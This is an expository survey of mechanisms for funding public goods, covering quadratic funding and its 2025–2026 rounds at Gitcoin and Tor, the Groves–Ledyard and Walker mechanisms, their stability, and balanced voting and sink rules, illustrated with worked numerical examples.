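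Buterin and colleagues give several reasons not to worry much about the tax. If most projects benefit only a small part of the population, each giver bears a tiny part of the match and can ignore it. People who pay without benefiting would want to make negative gifts, but the sponsor can forbid such gifts. Any remaining underfunding is about the same for every project, so it does not steer money to the wrong ones.

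A sponsor with limited money can pay only a fraction α of the match. Projects then stop growing when the marginal values add up to about 1/α, or 10 if α is 0.1. This leaves funding well below the efficient level, but a project with thousands of beneficiaries still gets more than it would from gifts alone, which would stop when the marginal values of n similar people added up to n. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) studies a fixed pool in which the mechanism also keeps the gifts, and finds that under perfect information the money tends towards the projects where it does the most good.

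Buterin and colleagues assumed in their analysis of quadratic funding that people know one another's values, but they thought their results did not depend heavily on this assumption. In *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, Freitas and Maldonado (2025) found that when values are private, quadratic funding is efficient only under precise conditions that a small change would break, and that the inefficiency grows with the population. This weakens the case for using it in large groups, which most need help with free-riding.

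Outside money has a cost too. If the sponsor is a government, it raises the money through taxes, which discourage work and trade. If raising 1 in tax costs society 1.3, the 600 needed to match three equal gifts of 100 costs 780, and the neighbours' footpath yields a gain of 720 instead of 900. Buterin and colleagues suggest that some underfunding may be desirable for this reason.

### Fake donors, friends and cartels

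People can also exploit a matching pool for profit. Suppose α is 0.1, and one person registers under 20 names and gives x under each name to her own project. She pays 20x and the project gets 0.1 × (20√x)² = 40x, so she doubles her money. This kind of fraud is profitable with more than 1/α names, and so is collusion among more than 1/α people. Buterin and colleagues concede that the mechanism cannot work without reliable identity checks.

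Buterin and colleagues are less worried about cartels. If 100 people each give 1,000 to a sham project, it gets 1,000,000, and each takes home 10,000. A member who secretly gives nothing still takes home 9,801 and saves 1,000, so members have reason to defect unless they can watch one another. This defence relies on the members being selfish. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge the paradox that a scheme meant to build communities works best among people without strong ties.

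In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved that quadratic funding spends too much when some givers care about others who benefit, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose each neighbour values the footpath at 20√F and counts the others' benefits at half weight. Each then gives as if the footpath were worth 40√F to them. Spending rises to 3,600, four times the efficient amount, and at that level the footpath is worth exactly what it costs, leaving no net gain. When the pool is fixed, the excess takes money from other projects.

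Miller and colleagues studied Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that has used quadratic funding since 2018, mostly for open-source software. Six of the eight volunteer managers they interviewed complained that the mechanism rewarded popularity too much. Miller and colleagues' alternative adds to the match for pairs of social groups instead of pairs of people, and counts only donors who belong to exactly one group in the pair. Since Gitcoin had little data about its donors, it treated everyone who gave to the same project as a group. Managers used this rule, or a blend of it with the original, in 32 of the 38 rounds after its introduction in late 2023. In simulations with 25 people, it produced more welfare than the original when people cared about one another. But half of the managers worried that it gave people less reason to take part, and one pointed out that it penalises donors who independently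 reach the same conclusions.

### What happened to the pools in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Gitcoin offered $300,000 in matching money for 64 projects. According to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, 1,286 donors gave $36,657. A round a year earlier, with $1.5 million in matching money, had drawn 28,190 donors, and one in April 2025 had drawn 9,991. The number of projects also fell, from 496 to 235 to 64, and the last round took place on a different platform, so the decline in donors does not show that they lost faith in the matching rule. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* reports that, to limit fraud, the organisers matched only gifts above $1 from donors who passed an identity check.

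The Tor Project, which develops software for anonymous browsing, tried quadratic funding in 2026. *Funding internet freedom together* reports that 580 donors gave $26,945 to ten projects and sponsors added $174,536. Under the quadratic formula, one well-known project, Onion Browser, earned 63% of the match. OnionShare, which raised $1,066 from about 53 donors, earned twice the share of the Miaan Group, which raised $2,628 from about 23. The organisers guaranteed every project at least $5,000 in total, and seven of the ten ended up with exactly that amount, so the gifts made no difference to their totals. Running the campaign took 15% of the funds raised.

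Sponsors supplied more than four-fifths of the money in both rounds, and sponsors can leave. In 2026 Gitcoin decided to end its grants programme in its existing form. *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026), the proposal for its replacement, recommended paying for grants out of investment yield and partners' money "instead of drawing down the matching pool". The new target is one unit of partner capital for each unit of Gitcoin's own (MathildaDV, 2026, *Q1 2026 Budget Report*).

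## The case for mechanisms that balance in Nash equilibrium

A group can balance its budget without an outside sponsor, and without anyone knowing its members' beliefs about one another, if it gives up dominant strategies. Groves and Ledyard required only that the efficient, balanced outcome be a Nash equilibrium. A message can then be a single number, and utility need not be quasi-linear. However, each person's best message depends on what the others send, so the group needs some way to reach the equilibrium.

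### The Groves–Ledyard rules

Ana, Ben and Cal want to hire a gardener at 12 an hour. If the gardener already works y hours a week, one more hour is worth 13 − y to Ana, 10 − y to Ben and 7 − y to Cal. These marginal values add up to the hourly wage of 12 when y is 6, so six hours is the efficient amount. Six hours are worth 60 to Ana, 42 to Ben and 24 to Cal, and cost 72, for a total gain of 54.

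Each person i sends a number m_i, the hours to add to what the others request. It can be negative. The gardener works y hours, the sum of the messages, and person i's whole bill is

C_i = a_i c y + (γ/2) [ ((n − 1)/n) (m_i − μ_i)² − s_i² ].

Here c is the cost per unit, a_i is i's fixed share of the cost, γ is a positive number set in advance, and μ_i is the average of the others' messages. The last term, s_i², measures the spread of the others' messages. It is the sum of their squared distances from μ_i, divided by n − 2, so the rules need at least three people. Each person therefore pays a share of the cost, plus a penalty for departing from the others' average, minus an amount that grows with the spread of the others' messages.

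With equal shares and γ = 1, the equilibrium messages are 5, 2 and −1.

| Person | Message | Others' average | Cost share | Penalty | Deduction | Bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 5 | 0.5 | 24 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 28.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 24 | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| Cal | −1 | 3.5 | 24 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 28.5 |

The bills add up to 72. They also cover the cost when the messages are not an equilibrium. If Cal sends 2 instead of −1, the gardener works nine hours, which cost 108, and the bills are 39, 34.5 and 34.5. *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods* (Groves and Ledyard, 1980) rewrites the formula to show why. The square bracket equals the squared distance of i's message from the group's average, minus the average of all such squared distances, all multiplied by n/(n − 2). These differences sum to zero over the group.

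To see why the equilibrium is efficient, suppose person i raises m_i slightly. The amount y rises equally, and i's bill rises at the rate

a_i c + γ (m_i − m̄),

where m̄ is the average of all the messages. The deduction plays no part, because it depends only on what the others send. In equilibrium each person's marginal value equals this rate. The shares a_i add up to 1 and the distances from the average add up to 0, so the marginal values add up to c, which is Samuelson's condition. For the neighbours the rates are 4 + 3 = 7, 4 and 4 − 3 = 1, and six hours is what each of them wants.

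Without the penalty (γ = 0), everyone would face a price of 4 an hour. Ana would want nine hours, Ben six and Cal three, and since each can move the total to any level, no set of messages would be a Nash equilibrium. The penalty raises the price for those who ask for more than average and lowers it for those who ask for less, until all three want the same number of hours.

The rules are a Groves mechanism with restricted reports. Sending m_i reports a marginal value of a_i c + γ(m_i − y/n), which falls at the rate γ/n as y rises. All the reported value functions therefore have the same quadratic shape, the exceptional case in which Groves transfers can balance for three or more people. Real values seldom have exactly this shape, so a person can only choose the message that makes the reported marginal value correct at the final amount. Because that choice depends on the others' messages, people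 generally have no dominant strategy, and the impossibility results for dominant strategies do not apply. If γ were 3, the assumed shape would match the neighbours' own values, each of them would have a dominant message, and the transfers would be −1.5, 3 and −1.5, as in the lamp example.

### Why equilibrium itself can force the budget to balance

Groves and Ledyard placed their mechanism in a complete economy, with firms, markets and prices for private goods. They remark that the government's budget must balance in any equilibrium of such an economy, provided that nobody's wants are ever fully satisfied.

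Such people spend everything they have left after tax. Suppose the neighbours own goods worth 300 in total and the gardener uses up 72 of this, leaving 228 to buy. If taxes raise 80, the neighbours have only 220 to spend, so goods worth 8 stay unsold and the economy is not in equilibrium. If taxes raise only 60, the neighbours try to buy 240 worth of goods when only 228 exist.

The surplus that the pivot mechanism discards corresponds to real goods that nobody consumes. Market clearing implies budget balance in this setting, so a rule that cannot balance the budget in some economy has no equilibrium there. Groves and Ledyard first proved their efficiency theorem for a broader class of rules that allowed unbalanced budgets, and pointed out that the theorem would be vacuous for any economy where balance was impossible. They wanted balance at every profile, not only in equilibrium, because the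 usual proofs that an equilibrium exists rely on it.

### Members who lose

At the equilibrium above, Cal pays 28.5 for a gardener worth 24, and so is 4.5 worse off than with no gardener. The harm can be larger for someone with unusual tastes. Suppose an hour is worth nothing to Cal and 12 − y to each of Ana and Ben. Six hours is still efficient, and the equilibrium messages are 4, 4 and −2. Ana and Ben pay 18 each, and Cal pays 36. Cal can't lower this bill by sending a different message, because asking for even fewer hours raises the penalty by more than it saves.

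Cal could not pay the bill with less than 36. Groves and Ledyard (1980) give a similar example, in which all members but one are identical and eager for the public good, and conclude that standard assumptions do not guarantee an equilibrium. Their existence proof adds an assumption that rules out efficient allocations in which nearly everything goes into public goods.

A larger γ brings the bills closer to equal shares. At γ = 3 Cal's loss in the first example is 1.5, and it shrinks towards zero as γ grows. But someone who places little value on the good can still lose under equal shares.

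The theory also assumes that each person takes the others' messages as given. Groves and Ledyard acknowledge that a sophisticated person can gain by anticipating how the others will react. In the first example, Cal could stick to a message of 4/3 instead of −1. Ana and Ben would adjust to 13/3 and 4/3, the gardener would work seven hours, and Cal would lose 2 instead of 4.5. The budget would still balance, but the total gain would fall from 54 to 52.5.

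### From free participation to Lindahl prices

Leonid Hurwicz looked for mechanisms whose equilibria are efficient and leave nobody worse off than before. In 1979 he proved that, under a mild continuity requirement, such mechanisms must deliver the Lindahl allocations (recounted in Healy and Mathevet, 2012, *Designing stable mechanisms for economic environments*).

In the gardener example, the Lindahl prices are 7, 4 and 1 an hour, the neighbours' marginal values at six hours. If the neighbours instead valued every hour at exactly 7, 4 and 1, however many hours there were, each hour would be worth 12 in total and cost 12, leaving no gain to share. If nobody may lose, nobody can gain either, so they must pay exactly 7, 4 and 1 for every hour. In equilibrium, Ana must also be unable to reach any outcome at less than 7 an hour by changing her message, because she would switch to it.

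Suppose the neighbours have their real tastes again but send the same messages. At 7 an hour Ana's favourite amount is six hours, and every other outcome she can reach costs her at least 7 an hour, so she has no reason to change her message. The same holds for Ben and Cal. Six hours at Lindahl prices is therefore an equilibrium of any mechanism that meets Hurwicz's conditions. This argument relies on the imagined neighbours having an equilibrium at six hours. Because their values are constant, every number of hours is efficient for them, and the continuity requirement ensures that six is an equilibrium.

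Hurwicz (1979), in *Outcome Functions Yielding Walrasian and Lindahl Allocations at Nash Equilibrium Points*, gave rules with this property, in which each person proposes both an amount and a price. Walker (1981), in *A Simple Incentive Compatible Scheme for Attaining Lindahl Allocations*, needed only one number per person. Arrange the members in a circle. The amount is again the sum of the messages, and person i pays a price per unit of

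p_i = c/n + m_(i+1) − m_(i+2),

which is an equal share of the cost plus the next person's message minus the message of the person after that. Each message is added to one person's price and subtracted from another's. The prices therefore sum to c, and the payments to cy, whatever people send. The rule needs at least three people, because in a group of two the person after next would be i.

Each person can change the amount but not their own price, so they choose a quantity as if buying at a fixed price. In equilibrium, everyone wants the same amount at prices that add up to the cost, so the outcome is a Lindahl allocation. In the gardener example, the equilibrium messages are 1, 4 and 1.

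| Person | Price per hour | Walker: bill | Walker: utility | Groves–Ledyard (γ = 1): utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 7 | 42 | 18 | 31.5 |
| Ben | 4 | 24 | 18 | 27 |
| Cal | 1 | 6 | 18 | −4.5 |

Both mechanisms achieve the full gain of 54. The three utilities are equal only because of the numbers in this example, but in any Lindahl equilibrium each person could have chosen zero units and paid nothing, so nobody loses by taking part.

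Healy and Mathevet show that Walker's structure is close to unavoidable when messages are single numbers, the rules are smooth, and people may have a wide enough range of tastes. For every equilibrium to be a Lindahl allocation under these conditions, each person must face a price per unit that depends only on the others' messages, with no penalty term. Otherwise, the combinations of amount and payment open to a person would form a curve instead of a straight line from the origin, as they do with the Groves–Ledyard penalty. Someone with certain tastes would then choose a point where their average price differs from their marginal value, which is not a Lindahl outcome.

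### Balance before the messages settle

People don't know each other's values, so they cannot work out the equilibrium in advance. *A General Mechanism Design Methodology for Social Utility Maximization with Linear Constraints* (2015) follows Groves and Ledyard in treating equilibrium as the point where an adjustment process settles, after people send messages, see the result and revise. It argues for balance off equilibrium because there is then no surplus or deficit at any step of the process.

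Some mechanisms balance the budget only in equilibrium, which is how *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (2017) defines budget balance. If the group carries out the result of every round, somebody must cover any shortages before equilibrium is reached. Healy and Mathevet point out that early surpluses need not offset later shortages, and that the total subsidy can depend heavily on where people start.

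An outcome can balance the budget and still be impossible to carry out. Suppose the neighbours use Walker's rules and begin with messages of zero. Each faces a price of 4, and their best replies are 9, 6 and 3. If all three send these at once, the total is 18 hours. The prices become 7, −2 and 7, and the bills are 126, −36 and 126, which add up to 216, the cost of 18 hours. But Cal, who values 18 hours at −36, owes 126. If each neighbour has 100 to spend, Ana and Cal would each have to consume −26 of private goods. In the next round the best replies are −3, 0 and −15, which add up to an impossible −18 hours of gardening.

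Van Essen and Walker make this complaint about the mechanisms of Groves and Ledyard, Hurwicz, and Walker. Theorists often avoid the problem by allowing unlimited debts and negative amounts, which does not help a group that has to act on each round's messages.

### Balance, short messages and stability

In the gardener example, the neighbours would move further from equilibrium every round under Walker's rules. The cause is general. Suppose the amount is the sum of the messages, and everyone's marginal value falls at the same rate b, so that i's marginal value is A_i − by for some constant A_i. Suppose also that each person's price depends only on the others' messages. Person i's best reply makes the total equal to (A_i − p_i)/b, so the message is that amount minus the others' total. Adding up these replies gives

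new total = (A_1 + … + A_n − c)/b − (n − 1) × old total,

because the prices sum to c. Whatever the price rule, its effects on the total cancel. Each round multiplies the error in the total by −(n − 1), which for three people is −2. Everyone tries to correct the whole error alone, and together they overcorrect.

Groves and Ledyard's penalty can dampen this reaction, because a person who moves away from the others pays for it. The same calculation for their rules multiplies the error by

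(n − 1)(γ/n − b) / (γ(n − 1)/n + b).

The gardener's hours then develop as follows if everyone starts at zero and replies to the previous round.

| Rules | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker | 18 | −18 | 54 | −90 |
| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 0.5 | 13.5 | −3.4 | 17.7 | −8.6 |
| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 1 | 10.8 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
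| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 30 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The process converges when γ exceeds bn(n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.75 here. A very large γ slows it down, because people then mostly copy one another. With 100 identical neighbours, the threshold would be 49.5. Muench and Walker found in 1983 that as an economy grows, the Groves–Ledyard mechanism becomes highly unstable if γ stays small, and that if γ grows, payoffs become so flat that people have little reason to find the equilibrium.

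A group that wants Lindahl outcomes cannot use this penalty. Healy and Mathevet prove that no smooth mechanism in which each person reports one number can be contractive and also reach Lindahl allocations for a wide range of tastes. In a contractive mechanism, the best replies to any two lists of messages are closer together than the lists themselves, by at least a fixed proportion. This guarantees a single equilibrium, and many forms of learning lead to it, including replying to an average of recent rounds.

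Having each person send two numbers gives the designer more freedom. Kim designed a stable mechanism of this kind for quasi-linear utility in 1993. In 2002, Chen introduced a family of mechanisms that are supermodular, meaning each person's best message rises when the others raise theirs. Healy and Mathevet caution that supermodularity is not enough when messages have no upper limit. If two people's best replies are each double the other's number, both replies rise together and the numbers grow without limit. Chen's mechanisms are also contractive, but they do not balance out of equilibrium. In the laboratory experiments in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* (Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker, 2012), Chen's mechanism converged fastest of the three but produced large imbalances on the way.

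Healy and Mathevet constructed a mechanism with both properties for five or more people. Each person requests an amount and guesses the next person's request, scaled down by a fixed factor. The group provides the average request, and people pay a penalty for wrong guesses. A person's price rises when the neighbour's guess about that person is high compared with the others' requests. Out of equilibrium the prices need not sum to the cost, so the mechanism avoids the cancellation above. An extra charge or refund, computed for each person from the others' messages only, balances the budget at every profile. In equilibrium all the guesses are right and everyone pays a Lindahl price.

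To choose the penalties, however, the designer must know upper and lower limits on how quickly anyone's marginal value can fall, and wider limits require harsher penalties. Stability therefore requires some prior knowledge, as the expected-externality mechanism did, although limits on tastes are easier to know than distributions of beliefs. The approach also relies on quasi-linear utility. Building on work by Jordan, Kim showed in 1987 that, for a certain class of more general preferences, every mechanism with Lindahl equilibria is unstable for at least one group.

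*A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei, 2026) proves that an adjustment process converges on average even when people see only noisy samples of their own satisfaction. Its mechanism divides limited capacity, such as road space or electricity for charging cars, among users who each get their own amount, so it does not cover public goods. The proof of budget balance also applies only at the equilibrium. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) studies adjustment towards Lindahl prices, but in markets without strategic messages, and notes that there was little earlier work on the subject.

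### Outcomes that are always feasible

Van Essen and Walker gave up a unique equilibrium so that the group could carry out every outcome. Each person proposes a maximum amount and a maximum price per unit, and may not offer more money than they have. If the proposed prices add up to less than the unit cost c, the group provides nothing and nobody pays. Otherwise it provides the smallest proposed amount, and each of the n people pays a price per unit of c/n plus their own proposed price minus the average proposed price.

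Suppose the neighbours all propose six hours, at prices of 8, 5 and 2 per hour. The proposals add up to 15, which is 3 more than the cost of an hour, so each neighbour pays 1 less than proposed and the prices are 7, 4 and 1. The prices sum to 12 for any proposals, and nobody ever pays more than they offered. A neighbour who proposes only what they would accept therefore never ends up worse off than without the gardener, in equilibrium or out of it.

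These rules have many equilibria, of which only the Lindahl allocation is efficient. Six hours is not an equilibrium at these proposals, since Ana could offer 5 instead of 8 and still get the gardener while paying less. Anyone can also veto the project by proposing zero hours. If two neighbours do so, no single person can change the result, so having no gardener is an equilibrium with a balanced budget.

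## The case for balancing the budget and accepting some wrong decisions

A group can keep honesty as a dominant strategy and keep all its money if it accepts that its decision will sometimes be wrong. Supporters of this approach object to money leaving the group, because whoever receives it profits from the members' disagreement. They also object to mechanisms that balance the budget through beliefs or equilibrium, because these need people to guess well about one another. A group that accepts both objections has to use a decision rule that sometimes chooses wrongly.

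Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, give the example of friends choosing a film. Under the pivot mechanism, a third party would have to take the surplus, which is impractical for an evening out. Nath and Sandholm rank budget balance above efficiency for groups like this.

The most familiar balanced rule is a vote with fixed cost shares. Ana votes for the bridge, Ben and Cal vote against it, and the neighbours give up a gain of 25. The pivot mechanism would have left them with 10, so the vote does worse in this case. But Drexl and Kleiner (2018) prove in *Why Voting?* that, averaged over the cases a group might face, a vote is often the best strategy-proof mechanism.

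### Why a balanced mechanism has to count votes

In Drexl and Kleiner's model, n people say yes or no to a proposal. Person i's net value θ_i can be any number in an interval that contains both gains and losses. The mechanism must meet four conditions.

- Honesty is a dominant strategy.
- Transfers never run a deficit, although they may leave a surplus.
- The decision is anonymous, meaning that it stays the same if two people swap reports.
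- Nobody does worse by taking part than by abstaining. An abstainer pays nothing but has to live with whatever the others decide.

The last condition still allows people to lose from the decision. Cal can end up 10 worse off with a bridge, as long as abstaining would not have spared him the loss.

Strategy-proofness fixes the form of the transfers, even when the decision rule is not efficient. Hold the others' reports fixed, and let x(θ_i) be 1 if the project goes ahead when i reports θ_i and 0 if it does not. Then x can only switch from 0 to 1 as i's report rises, and

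t_i = −θ_i x(θ_i) + ∫ x(β) dβ + h_i,

where the integral runs from 0 to θ_i and h_i depends only on the others' reports. The first two terms are a charge for changing the decision. If the project goes ahead only when Ana reports more than 15, and she reports 40, they come to −40 + 25 = −15, which is her pivot tax. If the switch happens at 0, they come to −40 + 40 = 0, and she pays nothing.

Drexl and Kleiner then show that h_i must always be zero, so the group can never return any of these charges. If h_i were negative, someone with a net value of 0 would abstain, because they do not care about the decision. If h_i were positive for some reports by the others, person i could send a report that leaves everyone without a charge. When the group would say yes with i at 0, i copies the highest of the others' reports, and when it would say no, i copies the lowest. In the yes case, the decision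 does not depend on i's report, so by anonymity it does not depend on the report of the person i copied, nor on that of anyone who reported less. For example, if Ana reports 40 and Cal reports −10, Ben copies Ana, the total is 70, and replacing any one report with 0 would not change the decision. Nobody pays, but i still receives h_i, because it does not depend on i's own report, and the group has a deficit.

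A mechanism of this kind never returns the money it collects, so its budget balances only if it never charges anyone. Its decision can then depend only on whether each report is positive or negative and, if the mechanism is anonymous, only on how many reports are positive. Drexl and Kleiner conclude that an anonymous mechanism meeting their other conditions balances its budget exactly when a qualified majority vote can implement it. In such a vote, the project goes ahead if at least k people say yes.

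They also compare simple majority voting with every other mechanism in the class. Whatever the values are, at least half the members do at least as well under the vote as under the other mechanism, because the winning side gets its preferred decision without paying. If the neighbours chose their rule after learning their values, Ben and Cal would choose the vote. This may help explain why voting is so common, but it is not evidence that voting produces a larger total.

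### When voting gives the largest expected total

Drexl and Kleiner compare mechanisms by their expected totals, counting money that leaves the group as a loss. They assume that the values are independent draws from one distribution, and they prove that if this distribution is regular, a qualified majority vote gives the highest expected total of any mechanism that meets the four conditions.

A distribution is regular in their sense if its hazard rates increase. For positive values, the hazard rate at θ is the density at θ divided by the probability of a value above θ, and a mirror-image condition covers negative values. The uniform, normal and exponential distributions are regular, but a distribution in which a few people care many times more than everyone else may not be.

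The proof rewrites the expected total as the average of

x(θ) · [ψ(θ_1) + … + ψ(θ_n)],

where x(θ) is 1 if the project goes ahead and 0 otherwise. For a supporter, ψ(θ_i) is the probability of a value above θ_i divided by the density at θ_i. For an opponent, it is minus the probability of a value below θ_i, again divided by the density. If values are spread evenly between −3 and 3, a supporter contributes 3 − θ_i. Someone with a value of 1 therefore adds 2 to the sum, and someone with a value of 2.5 adds only 0.5.

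The group would gain most from a rule that favours lukewarm supporters over keen ones. Approving a project for a lukewarm supporter means that keener supporters no longer have to pay to get their way, and many people are keener than 1 but few are keener than 2.5. People would not report honestly under such a rule, because that requires x never to fall as a report rises. The best remaining choice is to treat all supporters alike and all opponents alike, which is a vote.

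The number of votes required is the smallest k for which k average supporters would gain more in total than n − k average opponents would lose. Simple majority is best when gains and losses are symmetric. If supporters of a footbridge typically gain 40 and opponents typically lose 7.5, one yes vote out of three is enough, and the neighbours build their bridge. Somebody has to know these averages in advance, so the rule again depends on beliefs. However, mistaken beliefs affect only the quality of the decisions, since nobody gains by voting against their own preference.

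With two people and values spread evenly between −3 and 3, the best vote achieves three-quarters of first-best welfare and the pivot mechanism achieves half. If hazard rates decrease, however, the pivot mechanism is the best in the class, because a strong supporter then adds more to the sum than a weak one.

Voting also does badly when the number of supporters is unrelated to how much they care. Suppose half of a large town always favours a new road. In some years supporters gain 30 on average and opponents lose 10, and in other years supporters gain 10 and opponents lose 30. The vote count is the same in both kinds of year, so no threshold works for both. The pivot mechanism builds the road only when total gains exceed total losses, and its taxes shrink towards zero as the town grows. Drexl and Kleiner prove that in such cases it beats every voting rule once the population is large enough.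 If only the number of supporters varies from year to year, and not how much each side cares on average, voting remains best.

They consider the participation condition less important to their result than anonymity. They could not characterise the best rebates without the participation condition, but their numerical results suggest that a vote is often still the best choice.

### Leaving one person out

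A group can take account of how strongly its members feel without losing any money if it gives up anonymity. In the arrangement that Laffont and Maskin described in 1982, one member has no say, and the rest use the pivot mechanism and pay their taxes to that member, whom Nath and Sandholm call the sink.

| Sink | Decision | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | No bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
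| Ben | Bridge; Ana pays Ben 10 | 30 | 5 | −10 | 25 |
| Cal | Bridge; Ana pays Cal 5 | 35 | −5 | −5 | 25 |

The neighbours get the full 25 if Ben or Cal is the sink. If Ana is the sink, they get none of it, because the only person who wants the bridge has no say.

Nath and Sandholm prove that when a group chooses among several options, every deterministic, strategy-proof, balanced and neutral mechanism has at least one sink, a person whose values it ignores and who receives the others' payments. A neutral mechanism treats all options alike, so relabelling them only relabels the result.

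The proof builds on a theorem of Roberts, which *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes. If there are at least three options and people may value them in any way, every strategy-proof rule that can select each option maximises a weighted sum of the reported values, plus a fixed bonus for each option. Neutrality removes the bonuses. The remaining step is to show that at least one weight is zero.

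Suppose there are two people, Ana and Ben, and both weights are positive. Consider two cases in which Ben's values are the same but Ana's differ enough to change the decision. If payments sum to zero in both cases, we can subtract one equation from the other. The lump sum in Ana's payment cancels because it depends only on Ben's values. The difference between Ben's values for the two options must then equal an expression that contains only Ana's values. If Ben's value for one option rises by an amount too small to change either decision, his side of the equation changes but Ana's does not, so the budget fails to balance in at least one of the two cases.

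The theorem requires at least three options. For a yes-or-no choice, majority voting among three neighbours is strategy-proof, balanced and neutral, and it counts everyone's vote. But if the options are a stone bridge, a wooden bridge or no bridge, and the neighbours may value them in any way, no deterministic, strategy-proof and balanced mechanism can treat all the options equally and all the neighbours equally.

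### How much a sink costs

Let M be the largest difference that the choice can make to one person. Ignoring one person, the sink, reduces the group's total value by at most M, because the decision is the best one for everybody else. Nath and Sandholm divide this loss by M and by the number of people, n, which gives a worst case of 1/n. They prove that no deterministic, strategy-proof, balanced and neutral mechanism can do better. Two sinks would double the worst-case loss, and so would giving the other members unequal weights in the most extreme case. As the group grows, the worst-case total loss stays at M but is spread over more people.

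Majority voting can lose far more than a sink mechanism on a yes-or-no question. If 50 of 101 people would each gain M and the other 51 object very slightly, the majority rejects a total gain of almost 50M, while a sink mechanism could lose at most M.

Allowing some money to leave the group does not make the worst-case loss fall faster as the group grows. Nath and Sandholm measure loss as a weighted sum of the loss from wrong decisions and the money burned or brought in from outside. For any fixed positive weights, if values have no upper limit, the worst-case loss of a deterministic, strategy-proof and neutral mechanism cannot fall faster than 1/n, where n is the size of the group. This supports requiring balance, but it does not show which mechanism loses less in a group of a given size.

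If the group draws the sink at random, each neighbour has a one-in-three chance of having no say over the bridge, and the expected total is 16.7. With two options, the worst expected loss per head falls from 1/n to about 1/(2n). The worst case is a narrow win in which just over half the members each gain M and removing any one of them reverses the decision. A random draw picks one of these people only about half the time. When there are more options than people, drawing at random does not improve the worst case.

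Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues (2011), in *Budget-Balanced and Nearly Efficient Randomized Mechanisms*, credit Boi Faltings with the idea of a random sink and prove that it is the best mechanism within one class of rules for public goods. They also analyse a version that balances the budget without assigning the surplus to any one member.

Nath and Sandholm tested the random sink on real ratings of films from the MovieLens website and jokes from the Jester website. They repeatedly drew groups of between 10 and 210 users and treated their ratings as values. The average loss was about 5 times smaller than the worst-case bound for groups of 10, and almost 100 times smaller for groups of 210. These results probably overstate how well the mechanism performs. Most users had rated only some of the items, and Nath and Sandholm filled the gaps with random draws from each item's other ratings. This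 weakens any clusters of shared taste, so a large group tends to agree on whatever is popular, and leaving out one person rarely changes the decision.

Whether a sink does better than a vote depends on the size of the group. For four people with values spread evenly between −3 and 3, Drexl and Kleiner calculate an expected total of 1.22 with a sink and 1.13 with the best vote, where the first-best is 1.4. With three people, the vote does better. It still yields 1.13, while a sink leaves only two people to decide and yields 1.

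Drexl and Kleiner also explain why they exclude random mechanisms. A lottery treats everyone equally before the draw, but it can treat people with the same values very differently afterwards. They cite experiments in which people cared about equal treatment both before and after the draw. In the bridge example, Ben gains 5 if the draw makes him the sink and loses 5 if it picks Cal, even though everyone's values are the same in both cases.

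### Equal shares and goods of variable size

When a public good comes in different amounts, a vote with equal cost shares can work well. Suppose the neighbours split the cost of their lamps equally, each names a preferred number, and the group takes the middle one. If they value each lamp at 9, 6 and 3, their preferred numbers are also 9, 6 and 3, and the group chooses 6, which is efficient. Nobody can gain by lying, because a false report can only push the middle number further from what the liar wants. If Ana's value per lamp were 12, the efficient number would be 7, but the group would still choose 6, for a total net benefit of 72 instead of 73.5.

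Serizawa (1999), in *Strategy‐proof and Symmetric Social Choice Functions for Public Good Economies*, characterised the whole class of balanced rules to which this one belongs. The model has one private good and one public good, and it does not rely on quasi-linear utility. Rules must be balanced, strategy-proof and symmetric, which means that people with the same preferences pay equal shares of the cost. The first theorem assumes that each extra unit of the public good costs at least as much as the one before. With equal shares, each person then has a single preferred amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it, so nobody gains by lying when the rule picks the middle number. Two further theorems replace this assumption with other conditions. One requires that two people who swap preferences also swap outcomes, and the other requires that nobody ends up worse off than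 with no public good and no payment.

Shao and Zhou (2016), in *Voting and optimal provision of a public good*, reach a conclusion close to Drexl and Kleiner's without requiring a balanced budget. They look for the mechanism with the highest average efficiency among those that are strategy-proof, never run a deficit and satisfy an axiom they call kindness. For every fixed cost, the best one is a quota, under which the project goes ahead if enough people want it at an equal share of the cost. As Drexl and Kleiner point out, neither theorem implies the other, because the pivot mechanism is anonymous but not kind, and a kind mechanism need not be anonymous. Shao and Zhou also show that when people's values follow different distributions, a committee mechanism does better than every pivot mechanism.

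### Voting and coalitions

These results compare average totals, so they depend on how people's values are distributed. Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, argue for voting without assuming anything about that distribution. They instead require that no group can gain by coordinating false reports.

In their example, ten people consider a project that would cost each of them 4. Seven value it at 3 and three value it at 10, so it is worth 51 in total and costs 40. The pivot mechanism builds it, and nobody's report is decisive, so everyone pays exactly 4 and the budget balances. But the seven each lose 1. None of them can avoid this loss alone, but if all seven claim a value of 0, the reported total falls to 30, the group drops the project, and nobody pays anything.

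The efficient decision relies on information from people who would all be better off if they hid it. A majority vote rejects the project seven to three, an outcome the seven could have brought about anyway. If such coalitions are likely to form, the efficient mechanism would probably not have achieved the gain of 11 that the vote gives up.

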